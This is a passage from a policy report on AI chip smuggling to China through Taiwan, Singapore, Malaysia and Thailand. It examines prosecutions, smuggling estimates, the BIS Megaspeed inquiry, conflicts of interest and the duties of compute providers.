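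Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary had stricter rules than many governments. It sold servers with Nvidia B300 GPUs only to approved buyers who promised in writing not to re-export them, and it inspected the site for orders of eight or more. A trading company called Flying Tiger Tech obtained approval and ordered 130 servers, saying it would install them in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays a report by the trade newspaper Digitimes. The order passed its site inspection, allegedly with the help of complicit employees, and one manager allegedly received a share of the commissions. The authorities stopped 56 of the servers but failed to stop the other 74.

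Every safeguard in this system depended on people who worked for companies that earned money from the sale, and sometimes they earned money from it themselves. At Toamasina, a broker had to get around the random assignment of inspectors to reach a friendly one. A server buyer deals with the sales staff from the start, so he has plenty of time to find out who will help him.

Some smugglers managed without inside help. In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling chips worth $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025. Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets, yet it received more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and people with ties to China. The shipping papers described the chips as adapter cards and similar parts, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).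 The US Attorney called the case the first conviction for diverting AI technology. The false papers had to get past officers at the American border, so a weak transit state cannot explain this leak.

### Why Singapore's prosecutors charge fraud

Singapore's best-known case started, like Karni's, with an anonymous tip. In February 2025 police and customs officers raided several premises and arrested nine people. According to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the authorities had acted independently and not at the request of the United States. Investigators traced servers from Singapore to Malaysia but could not say whether the servers had stayed there.

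American chip controls have no direct force in Singapore. Its foreign minister has said the country will follow internationally agreed export controls but has no legal obligation to enforce those that another government imposes alone, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025). Prosecutors have therefore charged buyers with lying to the sellers. Between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia group of companies allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they were buying. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* describes similar charges against Li Ming, who controlled another company.

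In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person in the case, Shi Bingzhe, over two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions (CNA, *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*). The servers were worth over US$100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. No court has yet ruled on any of the charges. Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, and three companies in the group are contesting theirs.

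A fraud charge lets prosecutors convict someone for a false statement without proving that a chip reached China. But it requires that the seller was deceived, so it would be harder to use in a case like Taiwan's, where the seller's own employees are accused of knowing the truth. The charge also depends on sellers demanding an end-user statement, which they do largely because of American law.

Suspicion of Singapore had grown partly because the country accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in early 2025. The Singapore government said only 1 percent of Nvidia's chips physically came there. The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* adds that Nvidia later changed its reporting to classify sales by the location of the customer's headquarters. Billing data are very weak evidence of where chips go, because a company can place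 an order from Singapore for a data centre on another continent.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia passed the Strategic Trade Act 2010 after the Khan affair. The Act requires a permit to export, transship or bring in transit anything on a list of strategic items. Section 12 adds a "catch-all" for unlisted goods, which applies when someone knows, or has reason to believe, that the goods may help to make or deliver weapons of mass destruction.

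On 14 July 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia's trade ministry applied section 12 to AI chips. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reported that the rule took effect immediately. An exporter who suspects a forbidden use must tell the ministry at least 30 days before the export, and the ministry then decides whether to require a permit. The law firm Baker McKenzie says Malaysia largely copied the technical description of the chips from US regulations.

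Permit applicants must attach a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. For American chips, this leaves the hardest judgement, whether the buyer is acceptable, to licensing officers in Washington, which suits a ministry with few specialists. The requirement doesn't stop smugglers who never apply for a permit.

The rule may also be narrower than it sounds. A Chinese internet company that wants chips for a chatbot isn't building a weapon, so on a literal reading its supplier has nothing to report. Baker McKenzie says it is unclear whether the ministry will scrutinise such exports. Customs officials have so far taken a broad view and said that the shipments they seized needed a permit. Some chips may need one regardless of this rule because they are on the main list. If one of these cases reaches court, a defence lawyer could argue for the literal reading.

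Malaysian customs officers have since made two large seizures, both in the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's international airport. On 5 June 2026 they found 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, listed in the paperwork as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. On 15 October they found 30 more, worth 49.5 million ringgit, listed as "electronic components". Both consignments had come from abroad and were due to fly on to another Asian country, which officials did not name.

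Customs suspects that one syndicate was behind both shipments. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* puts the total for at least five linked cases at more than 100 million ringgit. The June and October seizures alone come to 102.4 million, so the other cases must have been small or involved goods with little declared value. Officials have questioned a Malaysian firm that handled the shipments but have announced no charges.

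At least one large system apparently reached China. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre had a system built by the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but said it did not know how the machine had reached China (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026)). If the server ever entered Malaysia, it left after the permit rule took effect.

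### How much evidence is there of bribed officials?

| Case | Status | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro and Company-1 | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive | False end-user papers, complicit company insiders, inspectors shown replicas |
| Flying Tiger, Taiwan | Charged | False end-user statement, complicit employees |
| Hao Global, Texas | Proved by guilty plea | False shipping papers |
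| Aperia, Singapore | Charged and contested | False end-user statements, no local law to enforce the American rule |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | Goods seized, inquiry open | None at the airport, where officers spotted the false declarations |
| Gigabyte server in Shanghai | Reported, with serial numbers matched by the maker | Unknown |

In the reported charges and official statements on these cases, nobody accuses a licensing officer, customs officer or government inspector of taking a bribe. The Commerce officer in the Supermicro case was allegedly lied to. The closest thing to a bribe is the Taiwanese manager's alleged share of the commissions, but that manager worked for a company rather than a government. Shi is charged in Singapore under a law whose title begins with "Corruption", but the charges concern laundering the proceeds of fraud.

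Bunn's definition of corruption also covers private employees, so it would include a director who secretly sold his company's servers to barred buyers. By that definition, corruption was central to the American and Taiwanese cases if the charges are true. But it took place inside companies, so anti-bribery training for customs officers would have had no effect on it.

The lack of allegations against officials doesn't show that they were honest. American prosecutors can convict a Supermicro executive without learning how the boxes left Southeast Asia or cleared customs in China. A false declaration doesn't rule out a bribe, since a bribed officer can use it as an excuse for letting the goods through.

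Still, there was probably little official bribery in this trade, because for most of the period few officials had the power to stop a shipment. Malaysia had no specific rule on AI chips until July 2025, and Singapore did not enforce the American one. Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is legal in China. The people most able to stop a large order worked for the sellers. Malaysia's new rule has changed this by letting customs officers and permit staff refuse a valuable shipment, which creates a reason to bribe them.

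### Capacity and choice in three countries

Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum argues in Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* that for many Southeast Asian governments "the real constraint is not political will but institutional capacity". American rules increasingly depend on who ultimately owns a customer. To identify that owner, a regulator may have to trace a chain of holding companies through the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong, and the chain can change with the next merger. Several regulators in the region lack the specialists to do this.

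His argument fits the tracing of owners better than the events so far. Singapore has the strongest institutions of the three countries in these cases. Its police seized 42 electronic devices within days of the first arrests, traced money through several banks, and froze or seized assets worth about S$56 million, most of it a bungalow that Wei is accused of buying with the proceeds. Singapore could presumably enforce the American controls at its ports, but it has chosen not to. Its business model also creates a weakness. According to a commentary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), officials watch the points where goods enter and leave but see little of what happens in the warehouses in between, where someone can relabel a box or change its route.

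Malaysia has less capacity than Singapore but has gone further in law. Mako credits it with the quickest response. But the ministry first used its section 12 power three years after the United States restricted the chips in 2022, although the power had existed since 2010. Lack of staff doesn't explain the delay well, since the directive mostly copied American definitions. Once the rule existed, customs officers at one airport found mislabelled servers twice in five months. How they chose those consignments is not public. If they relied on tips from abroad, the seizures are weaker evidence of Malaysia's own ability to detect smuggling.

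Thailand is harder to judge. Mako describes it as more exposed, with data centres expanding quickly and a firm close to the national AI programme under suspicion. American prosecutors brought the Supermicro case and a second case that involves a Thai company. Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Scandal Highlights Geopolitical Battle Over AI and Chip Exports* (2026) reported that from 19 November 2026 the United States required individual licences for top-end chips bound for Thailand. A week later, news emerged that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and others to suspend server deliveries to Thailand and neighbouring countries. A blanket suspension also harms honest Thai buyers, who lose access because suppliers do not trust the government to catch dishonest ones.

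### How many chips were smuggled?

Researchers have tried to estimate the total from the few cases that come to light. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired for training AI models that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

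The CNAS researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation. They gave each quantity they could not observe, such as the number of front companies or the size of each order, a plausible range based on known cases, and a computer drew random combinations from those ranges. They modelled small shipments through shell companies separately from large purchases by real cloud businesses that pass on part of what they buy. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

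Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026, measured in H100-equivalents because one newer chip can do the work of several older ones. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power in China. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also compares the estimates, including one by the newsletter ChinaTalk, by number of chips.

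| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

Epoch AI reached its figure by combining two estimates. For the supply-side estimate, it added up the chips in known allegations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the total to account for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the demand-side estimate, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the likely sales of each, which gave a median of 700,000. The combined median is closer to the higher figure partly because Epoch AI averaged random draws from two skewed distributions, which raises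 the median.

The supply-side estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is discovered. Suppose, to simplify, that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The total would be 1.5 million if investigators and journalists have discovered 10 percent of the trade, 600,000 if they have discovered 25 percent, and under 190,000 if they have discovered 80 percent. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at similar rates.

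The allegations are also concentrated in a few cases. Supermicro accounts for half of the 282,000, and another 39 percent comes from press reports about missing chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. Sun's guilty plea has strengthened the evidence for the Supermicro half since Epoch AI published its estimate. If Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be in a legitimate data centre, the supply estimate would drop sharply.

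The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS work would affect all three. They also draw on many of the same newspaper investigations.

Trade records provide a check independent of those reports. In a September 2026 analysis on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, Epoch AI compared Malaysian and Chinese records of the server trade between the two countries. For 2024 and 2025 together, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chupilkin and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for goods that vanished on the way to Central Asia. In the Malaysian case, more goods were recorded arriving than leaving, as one would expect if exporters lied to Malaysian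 customs and importers had no need to lie to Chinese customs.

Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap could also have other causes, since some of the servers may have held unrestricted chips, and goods made in Malaysia but shipped through another country could produce a similar mismatch. Still, its size suggests that more than a small number of chips get through.

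#### Nvidia's position

After the second American indictment involving Supermicro servers, Nvidia said that its due diligence "works well" and that the would-be smugglers had not received chips from it, in a statement quoted in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. That may well be true of the people in that indictment, but a company's record of the buyers it turned away cannot include those who fooled it. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors have since charged people who worked for Nvidia itself. The company's suspension of deliveries to Thailand and its neighbours, described in Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026), is also hard to reconcile with a belief that few chips are diverted.

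The estimates could still be too high, but even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 211,000 chips by the end of 2025, would be enough for several very large AI training projects.

#### Seizures against estimates

Malaysian customs has seized very little by comparison. The seizures linked to the syndicate are worth about $25 million at the exchange rate the Associated Press (2026) used. If the June and October servers held eight chips each, as is common, they contained about 800 chips, or less than 0.2 percent of Epoch AI's median.

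These figures don't give an interception rate because they cover different periods. If smugglers moved $1.5 billion a year through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, half of the two-year gap in the trade records, and continued at that rate in 2026, customs would have stopped less than 2 percent. If the permit rule had already deterred nine tenths of the trade, the same seizures would amount to about a sixth of what was left. The seizure figures are therefore consistent with either a failing control or a fairly good one.

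Investigations have stopped much more than routine border checks have. The US Attorney in Hsu's case said that his office had kept about $100 million of chips from going overseas, four times the value of the Malaysian seizures. Taiwan's authorities stopped 43 percent of the Flying Tiger order. An investigator who catches a repeat smuggler can also uncover earlier shipments, so Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of the trade eventually comes to light, even though officers intercept far less of it on the way. Late discovery hurts a smuggler less than seizure does, because by then the customer has received and paid for the chips, and the smuggler may have left for a country that will not extradite him.

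## What if the weakness lies in the country that writes the controls?

Malaysia's permit rule and Singapore's fraud charges both rely on American regulations, so both countries depend on how well BIS does its work. BIS can fail for the same three reasons as a customs service in a transit country: it may lack resources, its officials may take bribes, or their superiors may prefer not to enforce the rules.

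### A small agency for a large trade

Congress gave BIS $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. For 2027 the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the money would pay for 290 new special agents and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. These officers, who work from American embassies and consulates, carry out most end-use checks.

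BIS completed 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, and officers abroad did about 88 percent of them (Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*). That is around 65 checks for each of the 25 officers, or more than one a week. All but 54 of the checks took place after shipment, too late to prevent a diversion.

American firms export roughly $2 trillion of goods a year. Most need no licence, but the chip trade alone is worth far more than BIS's annual budget. In November 2025 one customer, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, imported Nvidia processors worth about $787 million into Malaysia, more than three times that budget.

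The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown, though mostly for other purposes. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. About 60 percent of the extra money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent most of that on controls against Russia and a new office for technology supply chains. It had no long-term workforce plan. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that his investigators had more leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The staffing figures make this easy to believe, although an agency head who is asking for money has a motive to say it.

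BIS points to penalties as a sign of strength. They rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a single $95 million penalty against the design-software firm Cadence made up almost nine tenths of the administrative penalties in 2025, so the increase is weak evidence of how many violations BIS can handle.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports. Judging agents by the fines they bring in is risky because it will push them towards established firms and away from smugglers. Cadence can pay $95 million, while Hao Global, the shell company in the Texas smuggling case, had almost no assets.

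### What happened in the Megaspeed inquiry?

A staff shortage doesn't explain the Megaspeed case well, because BIS had noticed the company by 2024. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rented computing power. The rentals were generally legal, but American officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China. Megaspeed denies this.

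On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement on the inquiry to correct what they called inaccurate reports. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the statement. Most other details come from newspapers that relied on unnamed officials or trade records.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry after its own monitoring finds suspicious activity | Joint statement |
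| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers visit Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel asks BIS investigators for a meeting | Press, unnamed officials |
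| Late 2025 | The Justice Department asks BIS to pause its work | Press, unnamed officials |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia processors | Press, Malaysian trade records |
| To about February 2026 | A Malaysian subsidiary continues to receive Nvidia chips | Press |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List | Official decision |

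The joint statement confirms that the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, but it announces no charges. It doesn't explain why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and it doesn't mention the Entity List.

#### The "no sell" list and the later shipments

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, received large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" listing, either from Nvidia or through third parties. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, Nvidia argues that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship.

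Nvidia's explanations are hard to reconcile. It says it cut off all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. But in November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut off business and been told it did not. Around August 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped because of bad publicity, which began only in October 2025. The "no sell" list may have applied to direct sales to the parent company, while hardware partners continued to supply the subsidiary. That would make such a list a fairly weak safeguard.

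Nvidia also did much of the checking. *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg investigation carried in Hindustan Times, says the company visited 12 facilities in three countries and then said that everything was where it should be. Trade records suggested that its count had missed 50,000 chips. Nvidia then said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but would not say how many chips it had found. Two of the eight data-centre operators on its list told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. As in the Taiwanese case, the company that checked the customer was also earning money from it.

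#### Teter's contact with BIS

In August 2025, after Singapore police had questioned Alice Huang, Teter called Kessler to ask whether BIS was involved. It was not. Teter also e-mailed BIS investigators to request a meeting, saying that Kessler had given him permission to contact them. They declined and forwarded the e-mail to Kessler, who told them to continue following normal procedure. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy*, citing The New York Times, reports that the approach alarmed some investigators because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject.

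Bloomberg's unnamed sources also say that over the following weeks BIS staff had to send requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a rule that applied to no other company. They say BIS made no progress after the Justice Department asked for the pause, although it had enough evidence to act. A BIS spokesperson replied that the bureau conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia says it talks to officials to provide information and help stop smugglers.

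The reporting did not establish that Nvidia improperly influenced the inquiry. Prosecutors normally join a BIS case once it becomes criminal. But NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that this handover was unusual, because BIS had spent months on the case and could have restricted Megaspeed's access to chips without a criminal charge.

Nvidia's dealings with Kessler may also have slowed the inquiry without anyone doing the company a favour. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a repost of other outlets' reporting, cites The Wall Street Journal's report that some Justice officials worried these dealings "had tainted the investigation". If that worry led to the pause, a lawful approach from a well-connected company was enough to stop the agency that could have acted fastest. The November 2025 shipment arrived around the same time.

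Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has since admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is no relation. The affair matters for enforcement because Nvidia was giving the government evidence about her firm. American officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Nvidia says Teter did not know about the affair when he called Kessler.

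Singapore's inquiry hasn't cleared Megaspeed either, although the company says the inquiry ended without action against it. HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞* reports that the Singapore government says it is still investigating the company and six other people. Police lacked the evidence to charge Alice Huang over the server purchases, but gave her a stern warning for deliberately playing down her role in the firm.

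#### Seventeen months to a listing

BIS did not need a conviction to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Once the company was listed, its suppliers would need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that many departments had pushed for the listing and that "Commerce had the pen" (Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule*). Commerce listed the company seventeen months after the site visit and less than four weeks after the press first reported US suspicions about Alice Huang.

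This looks like a complete file with no action, the sign of a state that chooses not to enforce, though the choice may have had nothing to do with Nvidia. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and had held off on listing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker. Commerce had also suspended until November 2026 a rule that would have extended listings to companies' affiliates. A pause this broad fits a decision about relations with China better than a favour to one Nvidia customer.

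The US listing of Megaspeed may have changed little by the time it came. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that it omitted a provision extending controls to more foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that the listing turned an ordinary licence requirement into a probable refusal. That seems right for the most advanced chips, but they had needed a licence for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand since 19 November, four days before the listing.

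### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest exists when an official's private interests could affect a public decision, whether or not they do. Two alleged conflicts of interest concern American chip policy.

The first involves a Malaysian data centre called A201, due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia servers. Its Singaporean operator, Bitdeer, plans to rent the servers' computing power to a Chinese technology company. Bitdeer is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick ran for decades and his sons now run. Swanson, Krolik and Mozur report in *Nvidia row* that Cantor acted as a sales agent for a Bitdeer share offering of up to $1 billion in 2026, while Lutnick argued for weaker controls on such data centres.

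The Commerce Department says that Lutnick has fully divested from Cantor, has complied with his ethics agreements and has not discussed Nvidia with the firm. Swanson and colleagues found no evidence that Cantor's investments influenced him, and they describe the data-centre business as a tiny part of Cantor's work. But Weinberger (2025) reports in *A case of nepotism?* that Lutnick's shares passed to his sons only in October 2025, months after he took office, under an ethics exemption. A White House spokesman said that the only special interest guiding Lutnick's decisions was the welfare of the American people.

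The remote-access rule of November 2026 also went against Bitdeer's apparent interest, because suppliers now need licences for chips going to data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. If Lutnick was protecting his family's client, he at most delayed the controls, and he could equally have opposed them because they reduce American chipmakers' sales.

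The second allegation involves the United Arab Emirates and World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, an investment firm tied to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, agreed to buy 49 percent of the company for $500 million. Tahnoon was seeking access to American AI chips at the time. The Wall Street Journal, which revealed the deal a year later, reported that $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities of the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy (Jaramillo, 2026, *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company*).

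Months after the purchase, the administration agreed to supply the UAE with AI chips that the Biden administration had withheld for fear they would end up in China (ABC News' *White House faces questions over UAE royal’s investment*). A World Liberty spokesman called any link between the investment and the chips "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the deal. The White House said that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflicts of interest. Its counsel said Witkoff had divested and took no part in official matters that could affect his finances.

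The order of events is weak evidence of a bargain. The administration later also allowed chip sales to China, so a general wish to sell American chips could explain the UAE approvals. But the investment can affect enforcement even if nobody made a bargain. A licensing officer who doubts that the chips will stay in the UAE now knows that refusing a licence could anger a business partner of the president's family. If the family of a transit country's president sold half of a company to a buyer seeking export licences, American officials would surely consider it a corruption risk.

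### What does discretion give an official to sell?

In 1988 the economist Robert Klitgaard summed up the conditions for corruption as monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a monopoly on licences for American chips, and its discretion over them grew in January 2026. Applicants to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China could previously expect a refusal, but BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that officials would judge these applications case by case.

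Suppose a Chinese company can earn $5,000 more (an invented figure) from each H200 than from the best chip it could otherwise buy. A licence for 75,000 chips, the number that Commerce approved for Alibaba, is worth $375 million to it. Under a complete ban or an open market, no official could grant or withhold that gain. When officials decide case by case, the applicant has a reason to spend up to $375 million to get the licence. It may spend the money on security measures that deserve approval, on lobbyists, or on bribes.

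Accountability is harder to provide, because outsiders can hardly tell a lenient decision from a corrupt one without seeing the reasons for it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to records that a House committee chairman released six months later. Approved buyers included firms with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted the shipments. Nobody has shown that any of these approvals was corrupt.

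A government can also openly grant licences in return for money. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the United States allowed the H200 sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The fee goes to the state, so this is not corruption, but it still gives the government a reason to approve doubtful buyers. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, the fee on the approved sales would bring in $5.5 billion, more than twenty times what BIS costs to run.

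Officials can also use their discretion to delay licences. *More Guards, No Guides* cites reports that BIS told licensing staff in 2025 not to discuss cases informally with applicants or comment on licences it was holding up. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also describes a department that engages less with industry. Limiting private conversations may give officials fewer chances to arrange a bribe. But it also makes political connections more valuable, because a small exporter with a stalled application has nobody to ask, while a chief executive who knows the president can still get through.

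Removing discretion altogether would be worse, because so many controlled goods are dual-use. Kessler has complained of the opposite problem, telling Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that licences "were being rubber-stamped" before the Trump administration.

### Lobbying within the law

Companies can weaken a control without paying anybody. Semafor reported that in January 2026 Teter told more than a dozen officials drafting conditions for the H200 licences that he was in a meeting with Trump and Jensen Huang, and said, "He wants this to go fast." The draft conditions required sellers to know their cloud customers before shipping and to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia called the cloud-customer condition a deal-killer and asked to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. BIS replied that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies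 and that four departments approve the final versions.

Raising the threshold for vetting can matter as much as bribing an inspector. Suppose a smuggler wants to buy 27,000 chips without being vetted. If the threshold is 3,000 chips per company, he needs at least nine front companies, and each one adds people who could inform on him. If the threshold is raised to 30,000, he needs only one, so his chance of being caught falls sharply even though nobody has acted corruptly.

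Lobbying works partly because the company usually knows more than the official. Former congressional staff told Semafor that in 2025 Nvidia dismissed a proposal to require that chips be locatable, saying this would need entirely new technology, and counted on most aides not knowing enough to argue. In late November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require a tracking tool for many overseas customers (Hindustan Times' *He Was Jensen Huang’s ‘Pit Bull’ in D.C. Now He’s Playing Defense*). The tool may not do everything the proposal demanded, but the speed of the change suggests that the technical obstacle was smaller than Nvidia had claimed. Aides with their own engineers could have tested the claim, so a government that lacks technical staff is easier to lobby.

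Officials can't stop listening to companies, because companies know where a rule will fail or harm lawful trade. Bad drafting also leaves gaps in the rules. On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department issued guidance to close a gap that may have let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Nvidia's best chips. According to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), the department acted after an unsigned paper about the gap had circulated in Washington. No one has publicly alleged that a bribe created the gap.

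The November 2026 rule will give companies more reason to lobby. Its licence requirement for advanced chips covers Indonesia and Brazil as well as the three countries above, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if they meet reporting requirements. An Indonesian cloud company will have to persuade BIS to approve a purchase that an American competitor in the same city only has to report.

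## What happens to oversight of compute providers where enforcement is weak?

An Indonesian cloud company that applies to BIS for chips will have to find out who will rent them. It can ask its customers for documents and look up their owners in public registers, some of which are in other countries. Under most of the duties that governments have placed on compute providers, or may place on them, a private firm does the checking but relies on records and officials that only a state can supply.

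| Duty | What the provider does | What the state has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Establishes who rents the chips and who owns or controls that company | A register of companies' real owners, with penalties for false entries |
| Record large workloads | Logs how many chips each customer used and for how long | A legal power to demand the logs, and staff who can read them |
| Secure the site | Guards the halls and accounts for each chip | Background checks on staff, police who investigate thefts |
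| Admit inspectors | Lets officials compare the chips on site with the records | Trained inspectors with a right of entry, import and electricity data |
| Cut off a barred user | Closes the account and watches for a return under another name | Courts that uphold the cancellation, a current list of barred users |

The state that fails to provide these things may be different from the one that hosts the data centre. A customer may be owned by a shell company registered abroad, and the experiment with invented consultants suggested that such companies can be registered in rich countries as well as in tax havens.

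Workload records can show that a customer kept 5,000 chips busy for two months, but not what the chips were computing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that auditors of the largest data centres could receive anonymised usage reports. He cites a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the customer's secrets. But somebody then has to visit the site and halt any undeclared run, and a regulator who lacks staff, or whose minister part-owns the data centre, may file the report and do nothing.

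Security is weak in rich countries too. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level is roughly what a company needs to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

### The American rule on remote access

The most demanding of these duties now come from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Besides the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, the rule controls data centres everywhere outside the United States. Anyone who sells or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau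 or any country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

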